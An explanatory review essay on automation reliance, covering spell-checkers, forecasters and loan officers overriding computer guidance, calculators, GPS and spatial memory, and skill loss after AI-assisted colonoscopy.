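Poor spellers have the most to gain from a spell-checker, because they make more of the errors it can catch. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, Riano and Margolin (2017) gave 64 college students a spelling test to separate good spellers from poor ones. The students then corrected the spelling in a story and wrote their own story about a picture, with or without a checker.

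In the correcting task, the checker raised the share of errors corrected more for poor spellers than for good ones. In the writing task, everyone made fewer spelling errors with the checker, but it did not reduce homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which". This is a milder result than Galletta's, because failing to help with homophones is different from making writers worse at catching them.

Poor spellers were also more likely than good spellers to say they put less effort into spelling when they had a checker. Riano and Margolin saw a risk that poor spellers would treat the checker as their only proofreading. Under the checking rule that may be a reasonable choice, since rereading helps poor spellers less, but they are also likely to have the most errors left to find.

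In *Spellcheck has a positive impact on spelling accuracy* (2020), O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues studied college students with dyslexia. A spell-checker made the students' spelling more accurate but did not otherwise change the quality of their essays. The researchers concluded that spell-checkers were suitable for exams, where British boards normally require schools to turn them off. Their finding supports letting dyslexic candidates use a spell-checker in any exam meant to test something other than spelling.

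### Do people forget how to spell?

Someone who lets software fix every misspelling might never learn the correct spellings. Fleming tested this in five studies in *Tools That Teach Too* (2019), a dissertation at the University of California, Merced. He compared spell-check, in which the user picks a correction for an underlined word, with autocorrect, in which the software makes the change by itself. Participants copied short passages and tried to correct the misspelled words, first without help, then with one of the tools, and finally without help again to measure what they had learned.

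In the first study, 18 students used the tools built into Microsoft Word. Those who had used spell-check left about 37% fewer errors in the final round than those who had used autocorrect (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 57%). But Word's autocorrect had also fixed fewer of the words, and every student who used it left at least two errors in the assisted round, so the result may not mean that choosing a correction teaches more than receiving one. In three further studies, Fleming used versions of autocorrect that supplied the right word more often, and found no reliable difference between the tools in what people learned.

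Two of the studies included a group that had no help in any round. One tested 56 people on 60 difficult words from a spelling bee for older adults. After allowing for first scores, spell-check users got more than twice as many words right at the end as the unaided group, and autocorrect users got about 1.8 times as many. The last study had 126 participants in seven groups, one of which copied passages that were already correct.

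| What people did in the middle round | Correct words in the final round, relative to the unaided group |
|---|---|
| Copied correctly spelled passages | 2.3 times |
| Chose corrections from a menu | 2.8 times |
| Had words corrected automatically | 2.9 times |
| Had words corrected automatically and highlighted | 2.8 times |
| Saw the right spelling, then retyped the whole word | 3.4 times |
| Saw the right spelling, then edited their own misspelling | 3.8 times |

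Only the last group did significantly better than the people who copied correct passages. Fleming suggests that editing their own attempt made this group think about what was wrong with it. The ordinary tools seem to have taught spelling mainly by showing people the right answer.

These results are evidence against the idea that using a checker immediately weakens spelling, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. Every test came in the same session and used the same words. The participants knew that their task was to correct spelling, so they had more reason to look at the corrections than someone writing a quick e-mail. The unaided group also had no way to learn the correct spellings, whereas in ordinary life people without a checker can ask someone or open a dictionary.

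The unaided groups also had no minimum score, whereas people in the tool groups had to spell at least 90% of the words correctly in the assisted round to stay in the study. This rule may have removed careless participants from the tool groups but not from the unaided groups, which would exaggerate the benefit of the tools. The comparison with people who copied correct passages is safer because they had to meet the same standard as the tool groups.

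### Student essays before and after checkers

Students' course essays show longer-term change. In 1984 Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford collected more than 21,000 marked papers from American first-year writing courses and counted the errors in a sample of 3,000. Almost all students then wrote by hand. Lunsford and Lunsford (2008) repeated the exercise in *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* with 877 papers, nearly all of them word-processed. In early 2006 about 30 volunteers checked most of these in a single day for some 40 types of error.

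In the 1980s, misspellings outnumbered every other kind of error by about three to one. Twenty years later they ranked fifth, at 6.5% of errors. Using the wrong word had become the most common error, rising from 7.8% to 13.7% of the total, although the earlier total left out misspellings.

Rates per 100 words are more informative than raw counts because the later papers were much longer. The rates for particular errors below are calculated from the published counts and average lengths. The rate for misspellings in the 1980s assumes that "three to one" means they were three times as frequent as the next most common error.

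| | 1980s papers | 2006 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 422 words | 1,038 words |
| Misspellings per 100 words | about 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Wrong words per 100 words | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| All errors per 100 words, with misspellings | about 3.0 | 2.45 |

Lunsford and Lunsford stress that the error rate has hardly changed since 1917. That is true of the two sets of papers compared here if misspellings are left out, but with misspellings included, the rate fell by about a fifth. Roughly four misspellings disappeared for each additional wrong word. Even if checkers had caused the whole increase in wrong words, students would still have made fewer errors in total.

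Some of the wrong words apparently came from checkers. One student who meant "frantic" wrote "fanatic". Macmillan's writing handbook explains that the student had typed "fantic" and the checker's first suggestion was "fanatic", which makes this a commission error. "Begging" in place of "beginning" looks more like an omission error, which no software marked and the writer did not catch. Word also put capital letters after the full stops in abbreviations, and students left them there. Other wrong words had nothing to do with spell-checking. Lunsford and Lunsford blame careless use of a thesaurus for "artistic" in place of "aesthetic", and confusion between similar-sounding words for "concur" in place of "conclude".

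The shift from misspellings to wrong words would be expected if students had come to rely on the checker and proofread less, but also if their proofreading had not changed at all. A student who never reread anything would have handed in "fantic" in 1984, a misspelling, and "fanatic" in 2006, a wrong word, without having become more careless.

Several other things changed between the two counts. In the 1980s most papers were personal stories, but by 2006 most were arguments, research reports or analyses of texts, which call for less familiar vocabulary. The earlier researchers removed papers obviously written by second-language writers, and the later ones kept them. Nobody recorded which students had used a checker or how carefully they had reread their work.

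The definition of a wrong word also changed. The 1980s count had a separate category for wrong or missing prepositions, with 1,580 cases, but the later readers counted some such errors as wrong words. Adding all 1,580 to the earlier total of wrong words would raise its rate to 0.30 per 100 words and shrink the increase by 2006 from 93% to 13%. The true increase is probably somewhere in between. The fall in misspellings is much too large to explain this way, so these counts are better evidence that checkers help than that they make people careless.

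### When the software rewrites the sentence

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can replace a whole sentence instead of underlining a word. Because it uses the surrounding words, it should catch "role-out" far more often than a word list can. The model's mistakes may be harder to see, because the new sentence is usually fluent and correctly spelled.

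"Multiple regressions were run" is a small example of the problem, since nothing on the page shows that the meaning has changed. Suppose a researcher writes "The drug did not significantly reduce deaths" and the software changes this to "The drug had no effect on deaths". The second version is smoother but claims more, because a trial can fail to detect an effect that exists. A reader checking the spelling and grammar would find nothing wrong. To catch the change, the researcher has to compare the new sentence with what the trial found.

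Writers are better placed to do this than Galletta's students were, because they know what they meant. But they have more to compare, since a red line points to one word, while a rewritten page may contain a change of meaning in any sentence. In Lijo's 2026 model, checking is worthwhile less often when errors are harder to find. Writers could therefore have good reason to check rewritten text less than they check a list of suggested spellings, even if the rewriting introduces just as many errors. For a short e-mail, comparing every sentence with the original could take as long as correcting it by hand, so the tool would save no work. These arguments are theoretical and not based on measurements of what writers do.

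A model that rewrites sentences may also teach less spelling than autocorrect does. Fleming's participants learned from autocorrect because the right spelling appeared where they had typed the wrong one. If a model replaces the whole sentence, the word the writer misspelled may not appear in the new version.

Researchers could adapt Galletta's design to measure how often people accept such changes. They could ask people to write a letter, plant five changes of meaning in a rewritten version, and count how many the writers let stand. A second group could receive the same changes marked on the page, which would help show whether writers miss them because they trust the software or because they can't easily see what it altered.

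## Workplace records: when forecasters and lenders override the computer

Unlike people using a spell-checker, weather offices and lenders often record both the computer's recommendation and the person's final choice, and they later learn whether it rained or the borrower repaid. Their records show that people can improve on the computer, but mostly in a small share of cases and when they have information it lacks.

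### "Meteorological cancer"

Leonard Snellman was head of scientific services for the US National Weather Service in the western states. His 1977 paper *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* describes a forecaster who comes to work, accepts the automated guidance, puts it into words and goes home without using his knowledge of meteorology. Snellman wrote that many forecasters already did this, and he called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading.

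Snellman accepted that the forecasters who had doubted computers in the 1950s had been wrong, but he objected to managers who wanted their staff to concentrate on the first few hours of each forecast and leave the rest to the computer guidance.

He also thought managers gave forecasters a bad incentive. They usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. Copying the guidance was therefore the safe choice, even when it looked wrong.

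Snellman acknowledged that he had little evidence that the habit was making forecasts worse. The national weather charts for 30 hours ahead had stopped improving after 1969. Forecasters might have been contributing less, or they may have reached the limit of what they could add to the guidance, which had itself not improved much since 1966. He suspected a bit of both. In Chicago, accuracy had slipped for six years and then risen for two, and he said he needed more information to be confident about the reason.

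### Ranking the offices

In December 1975 Snellman's region began to score its forecasters against the guidance on the chance of rain. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Suppose the guidance gives a 40% chance of rain for both Monday and Tuesday, a forecaster changes this to 70% for Monday and 10% for Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday.

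| | Monday (rain) | Tuesday (dry) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Forecaster | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.05 |

The forecaster has improved on the guidance by 81%. If it had rained only on Tuesday, her score would have been 0.65, much worse than the guidance's 0.26.

Over many forecasts, the Brier score rewards forecasters for issuing the probability they believe. Suppose the computer guidance gives a 40% chance of rain and the forecaster has good reason to believe 70%. If she is right about the odds, issuing 70% will give her an average score of 0.21, while repeating the guidance will give her 0.30 (lower is better). But about three such days in ten will be dry, and on those days the guidance will score better than she does. A boss who complains about those three days and ignores the other seven gives her a reason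 to issue 40% every time.

The region calculated how much each of its nine forecast offices had improved on the guidance, ranked the offices, and sent out the results every week. Comparing each office with its own guidance made the ranking fairer, because rain is easier to predict in some places than in others. By the end of March 1976 the region had scored about 12,800 forecasts, and all nine offices were outperforming the guidance.

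| Forecast period | Forecasters' Brier score | Guidance's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | 0.082 | 0.101 | 18.7% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 0.100 | 0.112 | 10.7% |
| 24 to 36 hours | 0.111 | 0.120 | 7.3% |
| All periods | 0.098 | 0.111 | 11.9% |

San Francisco had the largest improvement, about 23% overall and 35% in the first 12 hours. Snellman partly credited film loops of satellite pictures, which the office's forecasters could watch at any time. The loops let them see weather approaching after the computer had finished its calculation.

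The forecasters' lead over the guidance had been shrinking in earlier winters. Snellman reported that it grew again under the new programme, and that the region's rain forecasts were the best it had ever issued. He attributed this to motivation, which is plausible, but the evidence covers only one winter. The region had no comparison group of offices without rankings, and Snellman noted that the stations in the yearly averages changed between winters.

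The region also checked forecasts of cloud and visibility for 16 airports. Low cloud, with a base under 1,000 feet, can stop aircraft from landing. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of its occurrences, and the guidance predicted 11%. Yet the two scored about the same under the official system, because both were right nearly 90% of the time. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the score depended mostly on the many days without the hazard.

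The 28% should also be read with care, since the forecasters caught more low cloud mainly because they were more willing to predict it. The guidance predicted each class of low cloud only a third to a half as often as it occurred, while the forecasters predicted it nearly as often as it occurred. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about three in ten predictions of low cloud were right, whether they came from a forecaster or the guidance, so the forecasters must also have raised more false alarms. An airline would probably accept that, because carrying unneeded fuel is far less serious than arriving at a closed airport without enough.

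### What forecasters have added since

Guidance improved after 1977, leaving forecasters fewer errors to correct. In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, Brooks worked out how few from American temperature forecasts for 1993. The guidance for the next day's high or low was within 5°F (about 3°C) of the truth 85% of the time, and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. Brooks argued that hardly anyone benefits from correcting an error of less than 5°F, except near freezing. A forecaster who issues a high and a low every day makes 730 temperature forecasts a year, and only about 14 offer a chance to make a big difference.

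Brooks also showed how an average score can reward the wrong kind of override. He imagined two forecasters. One always knows whether the guidance is too high or too low, and moves it by 1°F in the right direction. The other changes it only when it is off by more than 10°F, and then issues exactly the right temperature. The first reduces the typical error (the root-mean-square error) by 17.4%, and the second by only 11.1%. But nobody would notice the first forecaster's changes, while the second prevents all the worst mistakes. An office could climb a ranking like Snellman's by making similarly small adjustments.

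The second forecaster's job is also harder than it sounds. As Brooks pointed out, computer models work best when the weather is simple. On days when the models fail badly, forecasters have to recognise that they are failing and then rely on their own understanding of the atmosphere.

Later comparisons found that forecasters could often beat a single computer model but struggled to beat an average of several. *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (Mass and Baars, 2005) compared official temperature and rain forecasts with those from individual models and with averages of the models. The averages matched or beat the forecasters at nearly all the places studied. Forecasters did best on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

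The pattern is similar for heavy rain. Novak and colleagues (2014) examined two decades of forecasts from the US Weather Prediction Center. Its forecasters beat two American models by 20% to 40%, and the leading European model by 5% to 15%, at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall over the next day. They did not beat the best guidance that combined many model runs and corrected their usual errors. When forecasters changed temperature guidance by 8°F or more, the changes generally helped a lot, which fits Brooks's argument. Franklin (2006) found in the *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that official storm-track forecasts for the 2005 hurricane season also consistently beat the individual physical models and much, but not all, of the averaged guidance.

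Part of a forecaster's skill was knowing which model to believe and when to choose something in between. Computers can do much of that too. *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (Mass, 2018) reported that a new automated blend of models predicted temperatures up to a week ahead at least as well as official forecasters, and predicted rain better. Mass wanted forecasters to stop editing routine forecasts and step in only on the rare occasions when the automated system was failing. That would leave them more time for severe weather and for explaining forecasts to the people who use them.

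One reader of his blog objected that average errors in temperature and rain are a poor guide to how well models forecast hurricanes, tornadoes or freezing rain. Another predicted that forecasters who rarely made forecasts would grow complacent and fail to notice when the models went wrong. Snellman had raised the same problem in 1977, when he asked whether an athlete could perform in the big games without ever practising.

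### Forecasts from machine learning

The guidance in these comparisons came from models that calculate the weather from physical laws, usually with statistical corrections afterwards. The newest models instead learn from decades of weather records how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into daily operation in February 2025, and the US weather agency followed in December. Both kept their physical models running. Hurricane forecasters in Miami also consulted an experimental model from Google DeepMind during the 2025 season, and it was among the best at predicting where storms would go.

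These models are too new to have a long record of overrides, and there seems to be no published count yet of how often forecasters change their output or whether the changes help. The models might make overriding easier, because a forecaster can compare them with physical models and look more closely when the two disagree. They might also make it harder. A forecaster who doubts a physical model can sometimes trace the error to a badly placed front or a missing observation, but it is harder to explain why a learned model produced a particular storm. Record-breaking weather is a particular worry, because the models have few past examples of it to learn from.

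Machine learning could also help forecasters choose where to look. *Towards a Future Forecast Process* (Ramsdale, 2024) describes research at Britain's Met Office that uses an archive of past severe-weather warnings. The aim is to recommend times and places for forecasters to examine, while people still make the final decision. This is a sensible answer to Brooks's problem of recognising the few days that matter, but it could lead to omission errors, since busy forecasters may not examine a place the system fails to recommend.

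### Approving below the cutoff and refusing above it

A loan officer can override a credit score by approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override) or refusing one who scored above it (a high-side override).

In early 1996 Larry Lindsey, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, was turned down for a Toys "R" Us credit card because his credit score was too low. Kevin Stein, of a California group that campaigns for fair lending, recalls the episode in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003). Lindsey's file apparently showed too many credit inquiries, which count against applicants because they can be a sign of seeking a lot of credit. A loan officer who knew Lindsey's job and salary could reasonably have overridden the score and approved the card.

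In the same collection, Michael LaCour-Little, of the mortgage lender Wells Fargo, argues that overrides are most common when a score leaves out something important, so a lender with many overrides may need a new score. On this view, a lender that bans overrides loses a warning that its formula is out of date.

Overrides can also reintroduce prejudice. The collection mentions a case involving the lender Deposit Guaranty, whose override process favoured white applicants. Stein therefore wanted only a few senior staff to be able to override, under clear rules and with written reasons. Dan Immergluck, another contributor, warned that a lender could make its own record look fair by leaving discretion to outside brokers.

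### Did loan officers make worse choices?

Rona-Tas cites three studies, published between 1977 and 1983, which found that loan officers tended to be wrong when they approved applicants whose scores fell below the cutoff. He argues that the studies should have compared these loans with loans to applicants just above the cutoff. Applicants below it are riskier on average, so even well-chosen overrides will usually do worse than the average loan.

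These invented figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. In this example, a lender makes £400 on each repaid loan and loses £3,000 on each default.

| Borrowers | Loans | Share who default | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the cutoff | 10,000 | 4% | £264 |
| Those just above the cutoff | 1,000 | 10% | £60 |
| Those below it whom an officer approved | 200 | 9% | £94 |

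The officers' choices default more than twice as often as the average borrower, so by the test in the early studies they look like mistakes. But they do no worse than borrowers whom the lender was happy to accept on their scores, and they make a profit. If 12% of all applicants just below the cutoff would have defaulted, lending to every one of them would have lost £8 a loan. The officers would have added value by picking out the better ones. (The difference between 9% and 10% is only two defaults in 200 loans, so it doesn't show that the officers beat the score.)

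Rona-Tas adds that the bank, not the model, chooses the cutoff. This choice also affects the test, because if a cautious bank sets the cutoff too high, an officer could approve people just below it at random and still make money.

He also complains that the early studies left out high-side overrides. The bank has no repayment records for these, so it can't tell whether the officer spotted a fraud or turned away a reliable customer.

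Later research on loan officers' discretion has not settled the matter. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) cites a 2013 study in which discretion helped to predict defaults beyond what public information could, and a 2011 study in which loans approved at officers' discretion performed no differently from other loans. By Rona-Tas's standard, the 2011 result might count in the officers' favour if those borrowers had looked riskier on paper.

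### Credit cards and mortgages

How often lenders override a score depends partly on what they use it for. For credit cards and personal loans, lenders often consider only the score and fairly rarely depart from the cutoff. In *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides*, written for the Boston Fed, the economist Stanley Longhofer says mortgage lenders use scoring differently.

Longhofer describes mortgage scoring as a way of sorting applications into Yes, No and Maybe. Lenders approve nearly all of the Yes group. The No group is small, because people with very poor prospects rarely finish an application. A person reviews the large Maybe group, looking for facts that the model cannot weigh. An applicant may have missed payments during an illness and since recovered. Longhofer argues that approving this applicant is not an override, because a Maybe is not a decision that the reviewer could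 overrule.

His distinction affects how we should interpret override and review rates. A card company with few overrides may have staff who defer to the score, or it may forbid them to override it. A mortgage lender whose staff review half of all applications may look sceptical of its software, when they are only reviewing the cases the software sent them. Neither figure measures how often a person would spot a wrong score. The mortgage system also does little to catch bad loans in the Yes group, since nobody has a reason to look at those applications closely.

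Reviewers may also have reasons not to override a bad result. Longhofer notes that a proper review takes effort, and that investors who buy mortgages from lenders may not want loans that the model turned down. An underwriter who approves such a loan could be right about the borrower and still leave the lender with a mortgage it cannot sell.

### Letting lenders adjust the score

Costello and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit, covering nearly 500,000 customers. The companies all subscribed to a service that used a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, to score customers and recommend a limit on how much each customer could owe. The researchers gave half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation.

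After the change, suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommended limits than the others, by 18% on average. They both raised and lowered limits, but their increases were much larger than their cuts. Their customers' payment records and credit scores then improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers.

The gain in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. A supplier who had dealt with such a firm for years could know things that were unavailable to the model. For public companies, and for private firms that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference.

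Suppliers also made large changes for customers that rival suppliers wanted. Those customers became worse credit risks than similar ones in the other group, but they placed more orders. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk in return for sales. Scoring these overrides only on late payments would make them look like a failure.

The paper acknowledges that the experiment was short and covered an unusual kind of lending, and that the researchers could not see what incentives each supplier's staff had. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and does not test the model on its own. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the scores.

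### A lender that wanted more overrides

Unlike Snellman's forecasters, who had little reason to depart from the guidance, loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender had an incentive to override its AI system. The company had let the system make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses, and the system began to reject too many applicants for the business to grow. The company hired loan officers to make the final decision after meeting each applicant online for about half an hour.

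*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the loans that these officers approved in 2024, 61% of which the AI system had recommended rejecting. For each loan, it compared the profit under the officer's terms with the profit calculated for the system's recommended terms. The officers' changes often made a large difference to profit, in either direction. They raised it in 52% of cases, but on average they cost the company about 0.5% of the amount lent.

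Officers tended to add more when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as an explanation of a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. They also did worse on complicated applications and unfamiliar industries and, to a smaller extent, in the half-hour before dinner.

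In July 2024 the company began giving explicit weight to defaults over the previous 12 months when it evaluated officers. After that, officers made better use of their extra information, and personal connections and Friday targets did less harm. Pressure from being behind colleagues did not ease, and complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because officers now had more to think about.

These are correlations from one company, and the other changes in 2024 could have affected them. The study also leaves out everyone the officers refused. If the officers were good at spotting bad borrowers whom the system would have accepted, the figures understate the value of their judgement.

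Algorithms can do better than people on difficult cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car loans in which an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with default rates 6.8% lower. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. Computers are well suited to complicated files full of numbers, and there is a better reason to involve a person when an applicant has unusual circumstances that are not in the file.

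A lender's instructions to its staff may matter as well. Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, ran a field experiment that encouraged some loan officers to question an AI system's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that these officers made more accurate and fairer decisions. Such instructions may help people overrule AI when it is wrong, though the benefit presumably depends on the officers having something useful to add.

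### When an override is worth making

An override can be worthwhile even if it is probably wrong, just as fishing crews could sensibly heed FitzRoy's storm warnings when most were false alarms. Suppose a forecaster sees a one-in-five chance of a violent storm where the guidance predicts a quiet day. She should issue a warning if the damage it could prevent is more than four times the harm from a false alarm. For an ordinary temperature forecast, the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong are roughly equal, so a change helps only if it is right more than half the time. Even then the benefit is small.

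A manager who only counted right and wrong departures would conclude that this forecaster should stop overriding the computer. To remove the penalty for justified departures, managers therefore need to judge each one by what the person knew and what was at stake. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, reports that participants at a 2004 American Meteorological Society forum generally agreed that average errors in temperature and rain probably hide what forecasters contribute, and that high-impact weather should count most. Brooks suggested scoring forecasters first on how well they recognise the days when a change could help, and then on how well they do on those days.

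People also need to know how often they are right when they override the computer, and they can learn that only from results. A San Francisco forecaster who used a satellite film saw by the next day whether the film had misled her and got a score within a week, so she could learn fairly quickly which of her hunches to trust. Violent storms are too rare for this, and even an experienced forecaster may have only a vague idea of how often her storm warnings are right.

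Loan officers get no feedback on their high-side overrides, in which they refuse applicants with good scores. A lender could get some of that feedback by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse. Some would default, but the cost should be modest because they all had acceptable scores. The lender would then find out whether its officers' doubts were worth acting on.

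## Long-term studies: skills after years of using a tool

The forecasters and loan officers who improved on a computer's output usually had information it lacked. A shopper with a calculator has no such advantage. If she means to multiply 19 by 21 but types 190, the display shows 3,990, and she will notice the mistake only if she knows the answer should be around 400. In the experiments with rigged calculators, students who did better on a numeracy test were more likely to suspect the calculator's wrong answers.

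People who have a skill don't always use it to check their tools. Robert Reys's good estimators and the strong writers in Dennis Galletta's experiment could have caught the errors that their tools made or missed, but often let them stand. Switching off the tool may get such people to use their skill again, but it won't help someone who has lost the skill or never learned it.

To find out whether a tool erodes a skill, researchers have to test people without it. They also need to know how well the same people would have done if they had never used it. Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether the heavy use or the weak skill came first. Testing people before and after they get the tool avoids that problem, but other things may change in the meantime. Random assignment deals with both problems, but few drivers would give up satnav for five years for a study, so randomised studies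 tend to be short.

### Pencil-and-paper arithmetic after calculators

In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of calculators in school maths. Aimee Ellington did the same with 54 studies in 2003. Both used meta-analysis, which converts each study's result to a common unit, the effect size, and then averages them:

effect size = (average score with calculators − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

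The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. An effect size of 0.25 would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

The best test of the early fears is how pupils who had used calculators did without them. Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who had used calculators alongside ordinary teaching did slightly better on pencil-and-paper tests in every grade except fourth (age nine or ten), where those who had used them for a sustained period did slightly worse. Ellington's results for tests without calculators were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held back pupils' skills. In both reviews, the average effect sizes for paper arithmetic were small, below 0.25 in either direction.

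Fourth-graders may have lost ground because they were still learning long multiplication and division, and the calculator replaced some of their practice. But they were only one grade out of 13, so the result could also be due to chance.

Pupils did much better when they could use calculators in the test as well. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, had already found this for computation, but it found very little benefit for pupils' understanding of concepts. Scores like these measure what a pupil and a calculator can do together, so they don't show whether the pupil could spot a mistake made by the person using the calculator.

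Early studies typically compared whole classes that used calculators with classes that did not, so a better teacher could have produced any difference in scores. Marilyn Suydam's review counted 43 comparisons in which the calculator group scored higher and only five in which the other group did, but that count doesn't reflect the size or quality of the studies. In 2008 a panel appointed by the US president accepted only 11 calculator studies as rigorous enough, nearly all of them more than 20 years old. The panel found little or no effect on calculation skills.

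Even so, the studies are good evidence against the strongest fear of the 1970s, that children who used calculators at school would never learn arithmetic. But they cover schools that kept teaching arithmetic, as the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had said they should, so they don't show what would happen if schools stopped.

Most of the studies also lasted weeks or months. An adult who has not done long division for 30 years is probably slower at it, but that is a guess based on how other skills fade. And most school tests reward exact answers, whereas the shopper needs only a rough one, which she could still get from knowing that 20 times 20 is 400 even if she had forgotten long division.

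### Learning a route and learning to navigate

A driver who follows a satnav across a strange town may be unable to find her way back without it. This may be because she never learned the route, not because she has lost any ability. A lasting loss would mean that years of using satnav had made her worse at learning new routes, even with the device switched off. Most experiments have measured only what people learn about a route they have just followed.

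In a 2008 experiment, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, one used paper maps, and one walked each route unaided after an experimenter had shown them the way. The GPS group walked further and stopped more often than the other groups. At the end of each route, participants pointed towards the start and drew the route's shape, and the GPS group did worse at both than the group that had been shown the way.

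The device may have been partly to blame. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers suggested that people were unused to the technology and that its screen was often too small to show both the walker and the destination. They also thought the constantly updated display encouraged people to look down instead of around them.

*Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* reports a later experiment that compared a paper map with a device that showed the route. People using the device simply followed it and were worse at recognising scenes they had passed. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes a driving-simulator study by Burnett and Lee. Half of the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked, while the others had 20 seconds with it and then followed spoken directions. The drivers with spoken directions learned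 less about the area, though some of that gap could come from the extra time the first group spent on the map.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a lasting loss of spatial memory. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two computer-generated mazes without a navigation aid. In one maze, participants learned which paths led to hidden objects. They could learn where a path lay in relation to landmarks ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or memorise a response ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The researchers then presented the paths in new pairs, so that the memorised responses were wrong and only participants who knew the layout did well. Participants drew a map of the other maze after exploring it.

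The researchers also estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. Drivers with more hours scored worse on the first trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22) and on map drawing (−0.22), and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation in scores. Six of the 11 measures had no reliable relationship with GPS hours.

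About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for an unplanned follow-up. Many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to show a steeper decline in map drawing (−0.52) and on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68). With 13 people, these figures are very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from −0.91 to −0.10.

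The results of the two rounds also differ. In the full group, greater lifetime GPS use was associated with lower scores on the first trial but had no clear relationship with scores on the second. In the follow-up, the pattern was reversed. A real effect could vary like this in so small a group, but chance could also produce the difference.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, but heavy users did not. However, those ratings predicted ability poorly in this study. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then made more mistakes. Some drivers could therefore have used GPS heavily because they were weak navigators, without rating themselves badly. The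 researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the follow-up and call for a larger study.

*How is GPS used?* notes that other studies have linked dependence on GPS to anxiety about finding the way and to a weaker sense of direction. This may be because people who rely on GPS stop practising navigation, but people who are already anxious about finding their way also have a good reason to use it.

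In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use had a small negative correlation with knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and with people's ratings of their own sense of direction (−0.25). It was not reliably correlated with success in finding the way (0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.41).

The results for knowledge of the surroundings depended on the type of study. All five correlational studies found that people who used GPS more, or looked at it longer, knew less. Of the six experiments that gave some people GPS and others a different aid or none, two found that the GPS group did worse, two found that it did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. If following GPS directions reliably stopped people from learning, the experiments should agree more. Miola and colleagues rated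 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

One of those experiments, by Fajnerová and colleagues, ran for three months and found no effect on people's sense of where places lay or on how efficiently they found their way. It had a high risk of bias, so it offers little reassurance. There is good evidence that satnav users sometimes fail to learn a route, but it remains a conjecture that they lose the ability to navigate in a lasting way.

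### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

Doctors who use AI to examine the bowel provide some of the most direct evidence on professional skill. In a colonoscopy, the doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, which are small growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. If the software misses one, the patient depends on the doctor to spot it.

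In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

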